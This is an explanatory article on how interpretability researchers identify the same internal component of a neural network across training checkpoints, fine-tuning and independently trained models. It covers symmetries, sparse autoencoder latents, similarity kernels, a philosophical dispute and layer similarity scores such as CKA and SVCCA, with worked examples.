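# Identifying the same internal component of a neural network across training checkpoints and inputs

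## Why is it hard to find the same component twice?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers choose the task and the data, but not what any particular weight ends up doing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards by looking for *components* in the trained network. A component is a part that they can single out and describe, such as a mechanism that copies a name from earlier in a sentence, or a pattern of internal activity that separates true statements from false ones.

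Researchers usually find a component in one network, at one point in training, on one set of inputs. Developers then go on training the network, turn it into a chat assistant, or replace it with a successor. Anyone who claims that a feature survives fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) assumes that researchers can find the feature again afterward and tell it from a similar one. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this task the correspondence problem, and say that methods for following a network through training differ mainly in how they solve it.

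### The parts of a network

One experiment introduces most of the vocabulary. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and had it answer TRUE or FALSE.

The model cuts a statement into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The numbers a layer computes are the layer's *activations*. They change from statement to statement, while the weights stay fixed. A *unit*, or neuron, is a single slot in a layer, identified by the layer and an index, such as unit 1,207 of layer 14.

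Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, which has 4,096 entries in this model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and adds its output back in. Two kinds of component do this reading and adding. *Attention heads* move information from one token to another. For example, a head might carry information about "Paris" to the end of the sentence. *MLP blocks* (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one token at a time and pass its numbers through a hidden layer of units.

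A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed mixture of all the dimensions. Du and colleagues computed a direction that runs from "false" to "true" by taking the average activation at the last token over true statements and subtracting the average over false ones. A *feature* is a property that the network represents, often as such a direction. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a feature off the activations. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts "true" if the total is high enough. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

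We look for directions rather than single units because single units often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller model used to separate these features. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, has its own direction and a rule for when it is active. For example, one latent might be active on the names of French cities.

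A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. For the city statements, it would contain whatever combines the city with the country and produces the verdict. Researchers test a proposed circuit by interfering with the computation. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by deleting everything in the activations that lies along the truth direction. *Patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. Du and colleagues ran the model on the Paris statement and saved its activations, then ran it on the Seattle statement, replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one. If this moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE, the saved activation carried relevant information. The influential activations were at three tokens: the city, the country and the last token of the prompt.

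A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The Allen Institute for AI saves one at least every 1,000 training steps and has published 267 for a single model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). With collections like that, researchers can look for a component in the same network at many points in its training.

### What has changed between the two sightings?

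How hard it is to find a component again depends on whether we are looking in the same network after more training, in a new network trained from scratch, or in the same network with only the inputs changed.

Training never reorders a network's units, so unit 1,207 of layer 14 in one checkpoint descends from unit 1,207 of layer 14 in any earlier checkpoint of the same run. The same is true of a fine-tuned model and its base model, since fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. However, the function a unit performed may have moved elsewhere in the network. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) tracked SAE features through the training of an image model and found that the great majority drifted towards earlier layers. Features identified after the first pass through the data moved from around layers 3–5 to around layers 1–3. Anyone who watched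 only layer 4 could have concluded that such a feature had disappeared.

A component's job can also stay in the same place during fine-tuning. Du and colleagues compared their patching maps for Llama-3.1-8B before and after it was fine-tuned into its chat version, and the two maps had a correlation of 0.99 on the city statements. Before comparing, they set effects in the weaker half of the range to zero, so the correlation shows only that the locations of the strong effects barely changed.

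Two independently trained networks do not share even this much. Suppose two people train the same architecture on the same data from different random starting weights. The index of a unit then carries no information at all, and a network with two hidden units is enough to see why. Let it take a number x and compute

f(x) = a₁·σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·σ(w₂x + b₂),

where w is a unit's incoming weight, b its bias (a constant added to the input), a its outgoing weight, and σ the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The table shows one such network and three altered copies.

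| Network | Unit 1 (w, b, a) | Unit 2 (w, b, a) | f(0) | f(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 2 | −1, 1, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Units swapped with all their weights | −1, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Only w and b swapped | −1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | 10, 0, 0.2 | −1, 1, 3 | 3 | 4 |

Swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights only changes the order of two terms in a sum, so the output is the same for every input x. If the outgoing weights aren't swapped too, the function changes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this result for a hidden layer of any width and calls it *permutation symmetry*. The symmetry also holds in deep networks. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) describes reordering the rows of a layer's weight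 matrix and its biases, then reordering the columns of the next layer's matrix to match.

A layer of n units has n! orderings, which for 256 units is more than 10⁵⁰⁰. All of them compute the same function, so training from a new random start is unlikely to arrive at the same ordering as an earlier run. Rescaling a unit can also leave the function unchanged. In the last row of the table, the unit's incoming weight and bias are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight is divided by ten. The function stays the same, but the unit's activation at x = 2 rises from 2 to 20. Matching units by raw activation size is therefore no more reliable than matching them by index.

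The attention heads within a layer are interchangeable in the same way. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, first wrote out by hand how a two-layer transformer might track nested brackets, then trained one to do it. In the handwritten version, head 0 of the first layer counted nesting depth and head 1 matched bracket types. In the trained network, head 2 did the counting and head 0 did the matching.

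Because of permutation symmetry, an index can't be relied on to identify the same component in two runs. The two networks may also differ in ways that no reordering would remove.

The remaining comparison is between different inputs to the same network. The weights are identical, so there is nothing to align, and only the way the network uses a component can differ. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities may not do so when the model flatters a user who is wrong. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that some truth directions in language models work across many kinds of input and others only within one. Adding a narrow direction to the activations raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, whereas adding the general one slightly degraded performance. So a direction can separate true from false across many kinds of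 input without driving the model's answers on any of them.

### Rotated coordinates and split features

Reordering changes the positions of units but leaves each unit intact. The residual stream allows a more disruptive change. In a hidden layer, the activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes the units special as axes. No such operation acts on the separate slots of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could therefore rotate the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. As with a map turned on a table, the distances stay the same but every coordinate changes. A direction written down as 4,096 numbers in one network may thus correspond to nothing in another network that computes the same function.

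McCann tested whether training produces such harmless rotations, using Pythia-70m, a small language model available in nine independently trained versions. An SAE from one version reconstructed activations in the middle and later layers of another version worse than always predicting their average would have. After a single fitted rotation, the same SAE recovered 85% to 99% of the variance, depending on the layer.

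An SAE can fail to transfer even between checkpoints of the same training run, where the indices are supposed to carry over. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one run, the share of variance explained fell from 0.91 on the SAE's own checkpoint to −0.86 on the other (a negative value again means worse than predicting the average). A fitted rotation brought it back to 0.73. Apparently, a direction's meaning can change as the same network continues training. Rotation does not account for all the differences between networks, however. Across the independently trained versions, a latent's activity in one network had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 with its activity in another, even after the rotation. The activations as a whole can therefore be reconstructed well even when individual features match rather poorly.

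After a reordering or rotation, each component still has a single counterpart, but features do not always have one. Barez and colleagues describe *feature splitting*, in which a small SAE may have one latent for the word "bank", while a larger SAE trained on the same activations may have one for investment banks and another for river banks. A method that pairs latents one to one must either match the old latent to only one of the new ones, which loses part of its meaning, or report that it has no match. In the related case of *feature absorption*, a latent for words beginning with "s" does not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word includes part of the "begins with s" direction. In these examples, the network is the same and only the SAE's dictionary differs. Even training the SAE with a new random seed can change which latents it learns. A feature that appears to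 split between two checkpoints may therefore have split in the network, or only in the analysis.

### A direction that is said to persist

Du and colleagues conclude that the truth direction found in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B persists in the chat version that its developer made from it. The directions found in the two versions have a high cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. A probe built from the base version's activations classified the chat version's activations on the city statements with 95.9% accuracy, against 94.7% for the chat version's own probe. Adding the base version's direction to the chat version's activations also shifted the answers between TRUE and FALSE about as effectively as adding the chat version's own direction.

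These tests are informative because they can fail. The same study extracted a direction for refusing harmful requests from both A and B. Adding B's own direction to its activations on harmless requests raised its refusal rate from 0% to 100%, while adding A's raised it only to 8%.

The tests all agree for the truth direction, but they can disagree for other components. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts in four base models and eight successors. The direction had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, yet the base model's probe, applied to them unchanged, scored almost the same. On the main test set, its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This is partly because a vector turned by 30°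 still has 87% of its length along its original direction.

Other studies find different cases in which a component meets one criterion but not another. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fixed at the start of reinforcement learning fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the run, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from using an old probe, and refitting could not recover the rest. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes trained on base models to detect who wrote a text. After fine-tuning, the probes still worked on the text's tokens, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. The truth direction also depends on the kind of truth being tested. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that fine-tuning moves the representation of sycophantic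 falsehoods away from that of other falsehoods.

When someone says that a direction found at checkpoint A persists at checkpoint B, they could mean that it is in the same place, points the same way, responds to the same inputs, has the same effect on the output, or performs the same step in the computation.

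## What can "the same component" mean?

For each of these five kinds of sameness, the table gives a definition, a test, and an example of ordinary work that relies on it.

| Sameness of | Two components are the same if they | How to test it | Work that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | have the same layer and index, or the same weights descended through training | Look up the index and the training history | Freezing certain units before fine-tuning |
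| Direction | point the same way in activation space, after any permitted change of coordinates | Measure the cosine between them | Running an old probe on a new checkpoint |
| Response | are active on the same inputs to the same degree | Run both on the same inputs and compare their activity | Keeping a latent's label, such as "French cities" |
| Effect | change the output in the same way when someone intervenes on them | Ablate or patch each one and compare the changes in output | Steering a model by adding a direction to its activations |
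| Role | perform the same step of the same algorithm, whatever parts carry it out | Change the value that the step should produce and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts | Explaining how a model does a task |

The definition of direction allows a change of coordinates because rotating the whole residual stream can leave a network's behaviour unchanged. The rotation has to fit the activations as a whole. Any direction can be rotated onto any other, so a rotation chosen to match a single pair would always pass the test.

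### Same in one way, different in another

Suppose that further training slowly changes the weights of the earlier network, which computes 2σ(x) + 3σ(1 − x), until its two hidden units have exchanged all their weights. The network still computes the same function. Unit 1 is in the same place, and its weights developed gradually from its old ones, but its activation at x = 2 has gone from 2 to 0, and unit 2 now computes what unit 1 used to compute.

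Two components can have the same role even when their responses and effects both differ. Imagine two networks that track how many brackets are open in a text, up to a maximum of ten. One has a unit whose activation equals the number of open brackets, and the other has a unit whose activation equals ten minus that number. Both units track the count, but one is most active when the other is at zero. Ablating the units by setting them to zero makes the first network behave as if no brackets were open and the second as if ten were.

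Two components can also have the same effect under an intervention while performing different steps. Suppose one component doubles a number and the next triples the result. Deleting either one makes the output zero, so an ablation test finds the same effect for both. But adding 1 to the doubler's output raises the final answer by 3, while adding 1 to the tripler's output raises it by 1. A claim that two components have the same effect is therefore incomplete unless the intervention is specified.

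### Direction, response and effect as three cosines

For SAE latents, some of these gaps have an exact mathematical form. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare latents from two SAEs that read the same layer of the same network. On input x, each latent adds a contribution h(x)·d to the SAE's reconstruction of the activation a(x). Here d is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and h(x) is its activity, which is never negative. For latent j in one SAE and latent k in the other, there are three similarity scores, or *kernels*:

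- **Decoder similarity:** s_dec = ⟨dⱼ, dₖ⟩, the cosine between the two directions.
- **Co-activation:** ρ_act = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²]), where E is the average over inputs.
- **Causal similarity:** s_caus = E⟨eⱼ, eₖ⟩ / √(E‖eⱼ‖² · E‖eₖ‖²), where eⱼ(x) = F(a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(a(x)).

F is the rest of the network, from this layer to an output such as the scores for each possible next token. So eⱼ(x) is the change in the output from removing latent j's contribution on input x. All three kernels are cosines. One compares two directions, another compares two records of activity across inputs, and the third compares two records of output changes.

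Suppose that on four inputs latent j has activity 2, 1, 0, 0 and latent k has 1, 2, 0, 0. The average product is 4/4 and both average squares are 5/4, so the co-activation is 0.8. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this score does not subtract the averages first, so latents that are nearly always on can score high even if they are unrelated. For example, if two latents each independently take the value 9 or 11 with equal probability, their correlation is 0 but their co-activation is 100/101, or about 0.99.

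Co-activation and causal similarity can also be used to compare components from two checkpoints, rather than from two SAEs on one network, because both checkpoints can run on the same inputs and produce scores for the same tokens. Decoder similarity is harder to apply because the two decoder directions belong to different activation spaces, which may need to be aligned first.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that direction and response do not constrain each other. Their proof consists of two small constructions.

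In one example, every activation is a multiple z of a single direction g, so z measures how strongly one feature is present. One latent has activity z when z is at most 2, and a second has activity z when z is above 2. Each is otherwise off. Both point along g, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their co-activation is 0.

In the other, every activation has the form z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are at right angles. Both latents have activity z, but one points along g₁ and the other along g₂, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their co-activation is 1.

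In both constructions the latents reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training a more accurate SAE would not remove the disagreement. Matching latents by direction would merge the weak and strong versions of the feature, while matching them by response would treat the two versions as unrelated. In the construction with g₁ and g₂, the two latents respond identically only because no input in the data separates the two directions.

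### When does the same effect follow?

Causal similarity combines the other two ingredients, at least when the effects are simple enough. The *Jacobian* J of F is a table of slopes: it gives the rate at which each output changes as each entry of the activation changes. For a small contribution, removing latent j changes the output by approximately −hⱼ(x)·Jdⱼ. If J is the same for every input, it comes out of the averages. The average product of the two effects is then E[hⱼhₖ]·⟨Jdⱼ, Jdₖ⟩, and dividing by the sizes of the effects gives

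s_caus = ρ_act × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ).

The last factor is the cosine between the two directions after the rest of the network has transformed them. For example, suppose latent j raises the scores of "Paris" and "France" equally, and latent k raises those of "Paris" and "Lyon" equally. Over those three tokens, the transformed directions are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5. If the latents' co-activation is 0.9, their causal similarity is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Co-activation alone would overstate their similarity, because they share only one of the two tokens whose scores each latent raises.

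The formula does not include the original angle between dⱼ and dₖ, which can be a badly misleading guide to causal similarity. For example, if u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a decoder similarity of 0.98. But if the later layers ignore u and respond only to v, the two latents push the output in opposite directions, and their causal similarity is the negative of their co-activation. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects, if the later layers map both to the same change in output.

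Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the formula also implies that causal similarity cannot exceed co-activation. This limit comes partly from measuring effects by ablation. The latents for weak and strong versions of one feature have a causal similarity of 0, because on any input, removing at least one of them changes nothing. Yet adding their shared direction to the activations would have the same effect whichever latent it came from. Steering tests, such as the one Du and colleagues ran on the truth direction, add a direction in this way, whether or not the latents are naturally active. Two components can therefore be interchangeable for steering but not for ablation.

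The factorisation needs J to be constant, which is exactly true when F is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. A transformer has many nonlinear steps between a middle layer and its output, so J varies with the input and causal similarity can exceed the ceiling set by co-activation. Suppose there are three inputs. Both latents have activity 1 on the first, only j does on the second, and only k does on the third, so their co-activation is 0.5. If the latents push the output in the same direction, but ten times as hard on the first input as on the others, their causal similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the ceiling in the general case is a version of co-activation that weights each input by how strongly the latents affect the output there.

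The first-order similarity also assumes that the removed contribution is small, whereas ablation removes all of it. In one of the paper's examples, F(z) = z + 9z³, removing a contribution of 1 at z = 0 changes the output by −10, while the slope there predicts −1. The paper does give a limit on this error, which is that the exact and first-order similarities differ by at most 2Rⱼ/Eⱼ + 2Rₖ/Eₖ. For each latent, E is the root-mean-square size of its exact effect and R is ½H√(𝔼[h⁴]), where h is the latent's activation and H is an upper limit on the curvature of F along the whole path from the original activation to the ablated one. Because R depends on the fourth power of h, a few inputs on which a latent is very active can make the guarantee useless.

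### Why a high similarity is not identity

Researchers often call two components the same if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a cosine of 0.9, and a direction turns by 10° from each checkpoint to the next, always in the same plane. Directions at neighbouring checkpoints have a cosine of 0.985, so they count as the same. Directions two checkpoints apart also count as the same, with a cosine of 0.940, but directions three checkpoints apart do not, because their cosine is 0.866. After nine steps, the direction has turned 90° and its cosine with the original is 0.

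So checkpoint 0 has "the same" direction as checkpoint 2, and checkpoint 2 has the same one as checkpoint 4, but checkpoints 0 and 4 have different ones. Similarity above a threshold therefore isn't identity, which is *transitive* (if A is B and B is C, then A is C). A stricter threshold only changes how many steps it takes for transitivity to fail. Comparing every checkpoint with one fixed reference doesn't restore it. Two checkpoints whose directions lie 20° from the reference on opposite sides both pass, with a cosine of 0.940, but their cosine with each other is 0.766. Of the five kinds of sameness, only place gives a strict identity without a threshold, because two units either have the same index or they don't.

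The size of the steps does not determine the total change. If each 10° turn were in a random direction, the expected cosine after nine steps would be 0.985⁹, or about 0.87, instead of 0, and it would take about 45 steps to fall to one half. A direction could also change a lot and then return. Finding out how far apart two checkpoints are therefore requires comparing them directly.

Whether an unbroken chain of close matches counts as persistence, or only a match between the first and last checkpoints, depends on what the claim is for. Someone who wants to run an old probe on a new checkpoint needs those two checkpoints to match. Nine small turns in the same plane can leave the feature at right angles to the old probe, even though each checkpoint closely matches the one before. Someone who wants to know when a feature formed, or which training data changed it, needs the chain. A close match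 between two features doesn't establish a common history, since networks trained from different random starts can have closely matching features.

Some claims need both, such as the claim that a feature was present throughout training. A match between the first and last checkpoints isn't enough, since the network could have lost the feature and learned it again. Refitting a probe at each checkpoint and comparing it with the previous one isn't enough either, because small errors can add up until the probe detects a different feature, without any single comparison looking wrong. Testing every refitted probe on one fixed set of labelled examples guards against this, provided the examples distinguish the original feature from its likely substitutes.

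Descent also allows branching, which identity does not. If the "bank" latent gradually split in two during training, both new latents would descend from it. They couldn't both be identical to it, because then they would be identical to each other.

### The dispute over comparing state spaces

Philosophers have also argued over whether similarity can stand in for identity. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) points out that cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not similar to explosions. In this example, the respect in which the things are similar changes between the two comparisons. The turning direction is in one way a worse case, because the first and last directions can be dissimilar even though every comparison along the way is in the same respect, the angle.

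Their broader point is that similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect, and it can matter which. Imitation diamonds resemble real ones, but a buyer who wants a diamond won't accept an imitation. Likewise, a high cosine between two directions is not enough by itself to predict what happens when someone ablates them.

The argument began when the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the meaning of a neural network's state depends on its position in activation space, with nearby states having similar meanings. In their 1992 book *Holism*, Fodor and Lepore objected that this works only within one space. To compare states from two networks, we would first need to know that the dimensions of their spaces stand for the same properties. They called this "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

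Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions needn't match, because one can compare distances. They published a fuller version in 2000. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same m inputs and record the hidden-layer activation for each.
2. Within each network, compute the distance between every pair of activations, which gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances.
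3. Compute the correlation between the two lists.

Suppose a network with two hidden units places red at (0, 0), yellow at (3, 0) and blue at (0, 4). The distances between these points are 3, 4 and 5. Another network with three hidden units places the same colours at (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 9), so the corresponding distances are 6, 8 and 10. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, although the networks differ in their number of units, their scale and the position of every point. Shifting, rotating or reflecting either space doesn't change the correlation.

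To test the method, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with three hidden units to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, as a stand-in for species with different senses, and trained five networks on each encoding. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were still above 0.8 for three of the encodings, but two of those encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, which makes the result less striking.

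A second experiment gives better evidence. Networks with between three and ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another but only 0.232 with the input patterns, so their similarity did not come simply from copying the inputs. But networks trained on two quite different encodings had a correlation of only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. All the networks had to produce the same five labels, so some of the similarity may only reflect that each one had learned to separate the five groups.

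Churchland took this as a decisive answer, but Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that it answered a different question. They had asked about dimensions that are properties, such as hardness or weight, whereas the dimensions of a network's activation space are neurons. Suppose two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are alive. Their ideas of a rock match on every dimension they share, but it is far from clear that the ideas are similar overall.

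They also deny that the method finds the same state even in a purely neural sense. A certain pattern of activity in a group of neurons might cause an animal to flee. If the group were put into a larger brain with all its internal connections intact, the same pattern might cause something else, or nothing, depending on how the rest of the brain responds to it. This objection targets the idea of embedding a small space in a larger one, which the distance method does not require. But it applies directly to claims about components, because a component's effect or role can change even when its weights stay fixed, if training has changed the layers that use its output.

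The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that Churchland met the challenge of comparing networks with different structures, but that a traditional theory of meaning based on similarity still faces severe obstacles. It also reports Calvo Garzón's objection that two people who know very different things about their own grandmothers will have very different patterns of activity for "grandmother", even if they share the concept. Similarly, learning new facts between checkpoints could change the distances around a feature and lower the score, even if the feature's function stayed the same.

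High scores can mislead too. If every red object in a test set is round and every blue one is square, a network that represents only colour and a network that represents only shape can have exactly the same distances. Neuroscientists now compare distances in much the same way, calling it *representational similarity analysis*, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory findings in that field could arise from wrong inferences about mechanism. Even with well-chosen test inputs, the score compares whole layers. Rotating a layer leaves every distance unchanged, so a perfect match between two layers doesn't show which direction in one corresponds to a given direction in the other.

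## What do layer similarity scores such as SVCCA and CKA show?

Laakso and Cottrell could compare networks without matching their units because they compared distances between activations. The layer similarity scores now common in machine learning don't require matching units either. A researcher runs two layers on the same inputs and gets one number for how similar they are. The layers can come from two checkpoints of one run or from networks that never shared any weights.

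### How to compute four of the scores

Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each unit. Let Y be the same kind of table for the other layer, with the same inputs in the same order. The layers may have different numbers of units. Every method below starts by subtracting each column's average, so adding a constant to a unit's activation does not change the score.

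*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) searches for combinations of units that behave alike:

1. Choose a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y so that the correlation between the two sums, across inputs, is as high as possible. This correlation is ρ₁.
2. Choose another pair of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the sums already chosen from its own layer. This gives ρ₂.
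3. Continue until the narrower layer, with p units, has no directions left, then take the average, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) added a step before CCA, because many directions in a layer vary very little and consist mostly of noise. Their method, *singular vector CCA* (SVCCA), first finds each layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. It keeps enough of these to account for 99% of the variance, then applies CCA to the activations along them.

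Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed *linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) instead:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. YᵀX holds the dot product between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. We get the same score by comparing inputs rather than units. The table XXᵀ holds the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ. It is therefore a close relative of Laakso and Cottrell's method, with dot products in place of distances.

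The *orthogonal Procrustes distance* is what remains after rotating one layer onto the other as well as possible:

d = min ‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖₊,

where R ranges over all rotations and reflections and ‖·‖₊ is the sum of a table's singular values. The narrower layer needs extra columns of zeros if the widths differ. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale X and Y to have norm 1, so that the distance lies between 0 and 2.

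The table shows which changes to a layer leave each score untouched.

| Change to one layer | CCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering its units | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotating its activation space | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying all activations by one positive number | Same | Same | Same | Same, if scaled to norm 1 |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Same | Same only if the 99% cut keeps the same subspace | Changes | Changes |

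Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that a similarity measure cannot distinguish two layers that differ only by a transformation to which the measure is invariant. Choosing a score therefore means deciding which differences between layers matter.

Raghu and colleagues wanted CCA's broad invariance because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible stretch or rotation. Kornblith and colleagues argue that this invariance is too broad, because training depends on the scale of different directions and networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on which directions are large. They also prove that a score with this invariance cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs. For example, on four inputs, any three units whose activity is linearly independent after centering can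 be combined to produce any centered pattern. CCA therefore gives 1 for every pair of layers with three such units, even if one layer is random.

Neither choice fits a hidden layer exactly. Rescaling one hidden unit can leave the function unchanged, as in the two-unit network from the beginning, but it would change CKA. Rotating the hidden units generally changes the function but not CKA. CKA suits the residual stream better, where a rotation can leave the function unchanged.

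### A unit that vanishes without lowering the score

A layer with two units is enough to see what these scores can miss. On four inputs, let

a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1), c = (1, −1, −1, 1).

The activation patterns a, b and c each average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. At checkpoint A, the layer's two units have activations 10a and b. At checkpoint B, they have activations 10a and c. The second unit is in the same position at both checkpoints, but its activations at B are uncorrelated with those at A.

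For CKA, the only nonzero entry of YᵀX is the dot product of 10a with itself, which is 400. XᵀX and YᵀY each have 400 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so CKA = 400² / (400² + 4²) = 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999. The pattern a accounts for 400/404 of the variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA drops b and c before comparing and gives exactly 1. CCA without this step gives correlations of 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

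The next table repeats the calculation with other amplitudes for the first unit.

| First unit | Its share of the variance | Linear CKA | SVCCA | Mean CCA | Procrustes (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a | 99.0% | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 9a | 98.8% | 0.9998 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 3a | 90% | 0.988 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| a | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The replacement is equally complete in every row. SVCCA falls from 1 to 0.5 when the amplitude changes from 10 to 9, because it then no longer discards b and c. CKA has no such sudden drop, but it weights large directions more than in proportion to their variance. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA is a version of CCA that weights each pair of principal components by the product of their variances. The first unit has 100 times the variance of the second, so agreement on it counts 10,000 times as much.

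The small second unit may still determine the network's output. If the next layer uses only that unit, checkpoints A and B produce opposite outputs on the third and fourth inputs.

CKA can also fall close to zero when the network's function has not changed. For example, if a layer has units a and b, adding a third unit with activation 10c and an outgoing weight of zero leaves the output the same for every input, but the CKA between the old and new layers is 0.014. Davari and colleagues showed that one can drive CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes, as Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) note in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*.

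Rotating the activation space can change individual units without changing CKA. Replacing the same units a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 rotates the space by 45°. CKA between the old and new layers is exactly 1, but neither new unit has a correlation above 0.71 with either old one. The label "active on inputs 1 and 2", which described the first old unit, fits no unit in the new layer.

### Layers that settle early and layers that correspond

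Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to study how layers develop during training. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared every layer at many points in training with every layer at the end. In a pattern they called convergence from the bottom up, layers close to the input reached their final form first and later layers followed, except for the very top ones.

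*Freeze Training* applies this finding by freezing each layer after a share of the training time that matches its depth, so the third of ten layers would stop changing after 30%. This saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. The result supports the idea that the lower layers had little left to learn, although freezing may also have helped by limiting overfitting, as stopping training early often does. It doesn't show that individual units had settled, because SVCCA similarity can stay at 1 while the units within a layer keep exchanging and mixing their responses.

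Kornblith and colleagues doubted that SVCCA could distinguish between layers. They trained ten networks of identical design from different starting weights, then took each layer of one network and looked for the most similar layer in another. With a good similarity score, this should usually be the layer at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA and 45.4% with linear regression. The two versions of SVCCA they tried found the matching layer 9.9% and 15.1% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

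The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every score did better than chance and one version of CCA was among the best. A score can also do well on this test by matching layers at the same depth, and a layer's largest directions may be enough for that. The team found that the penultimate layers of two image classifiers agreed in only about ten dimensions, the number of classes in the data. CKA can identify such a layer from those dimensions alone.

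CKA also helped find redundant layers. In a network eight times as deep as the basic design, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and classifiers trained on those layers no longer improved with depth. But *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that high CKA between successive layers shows that their geometry is similar, not that the later layer copies the earlier one.

### Do the scores track behavior?

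Ding and colleagues tested the scores against what networks can do. They reasoned that a good measure should respond to changes that affect behavior and ignore those that don't. The scores they tested included *projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of the layer.

The first comparison used copies of BERT, a 12-layer language model, trained from different random seeds. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of a second copy than from any other layer in its own network. CKA could distinguish the second copy's layer 7 from the first copy's layers 4 and 10.

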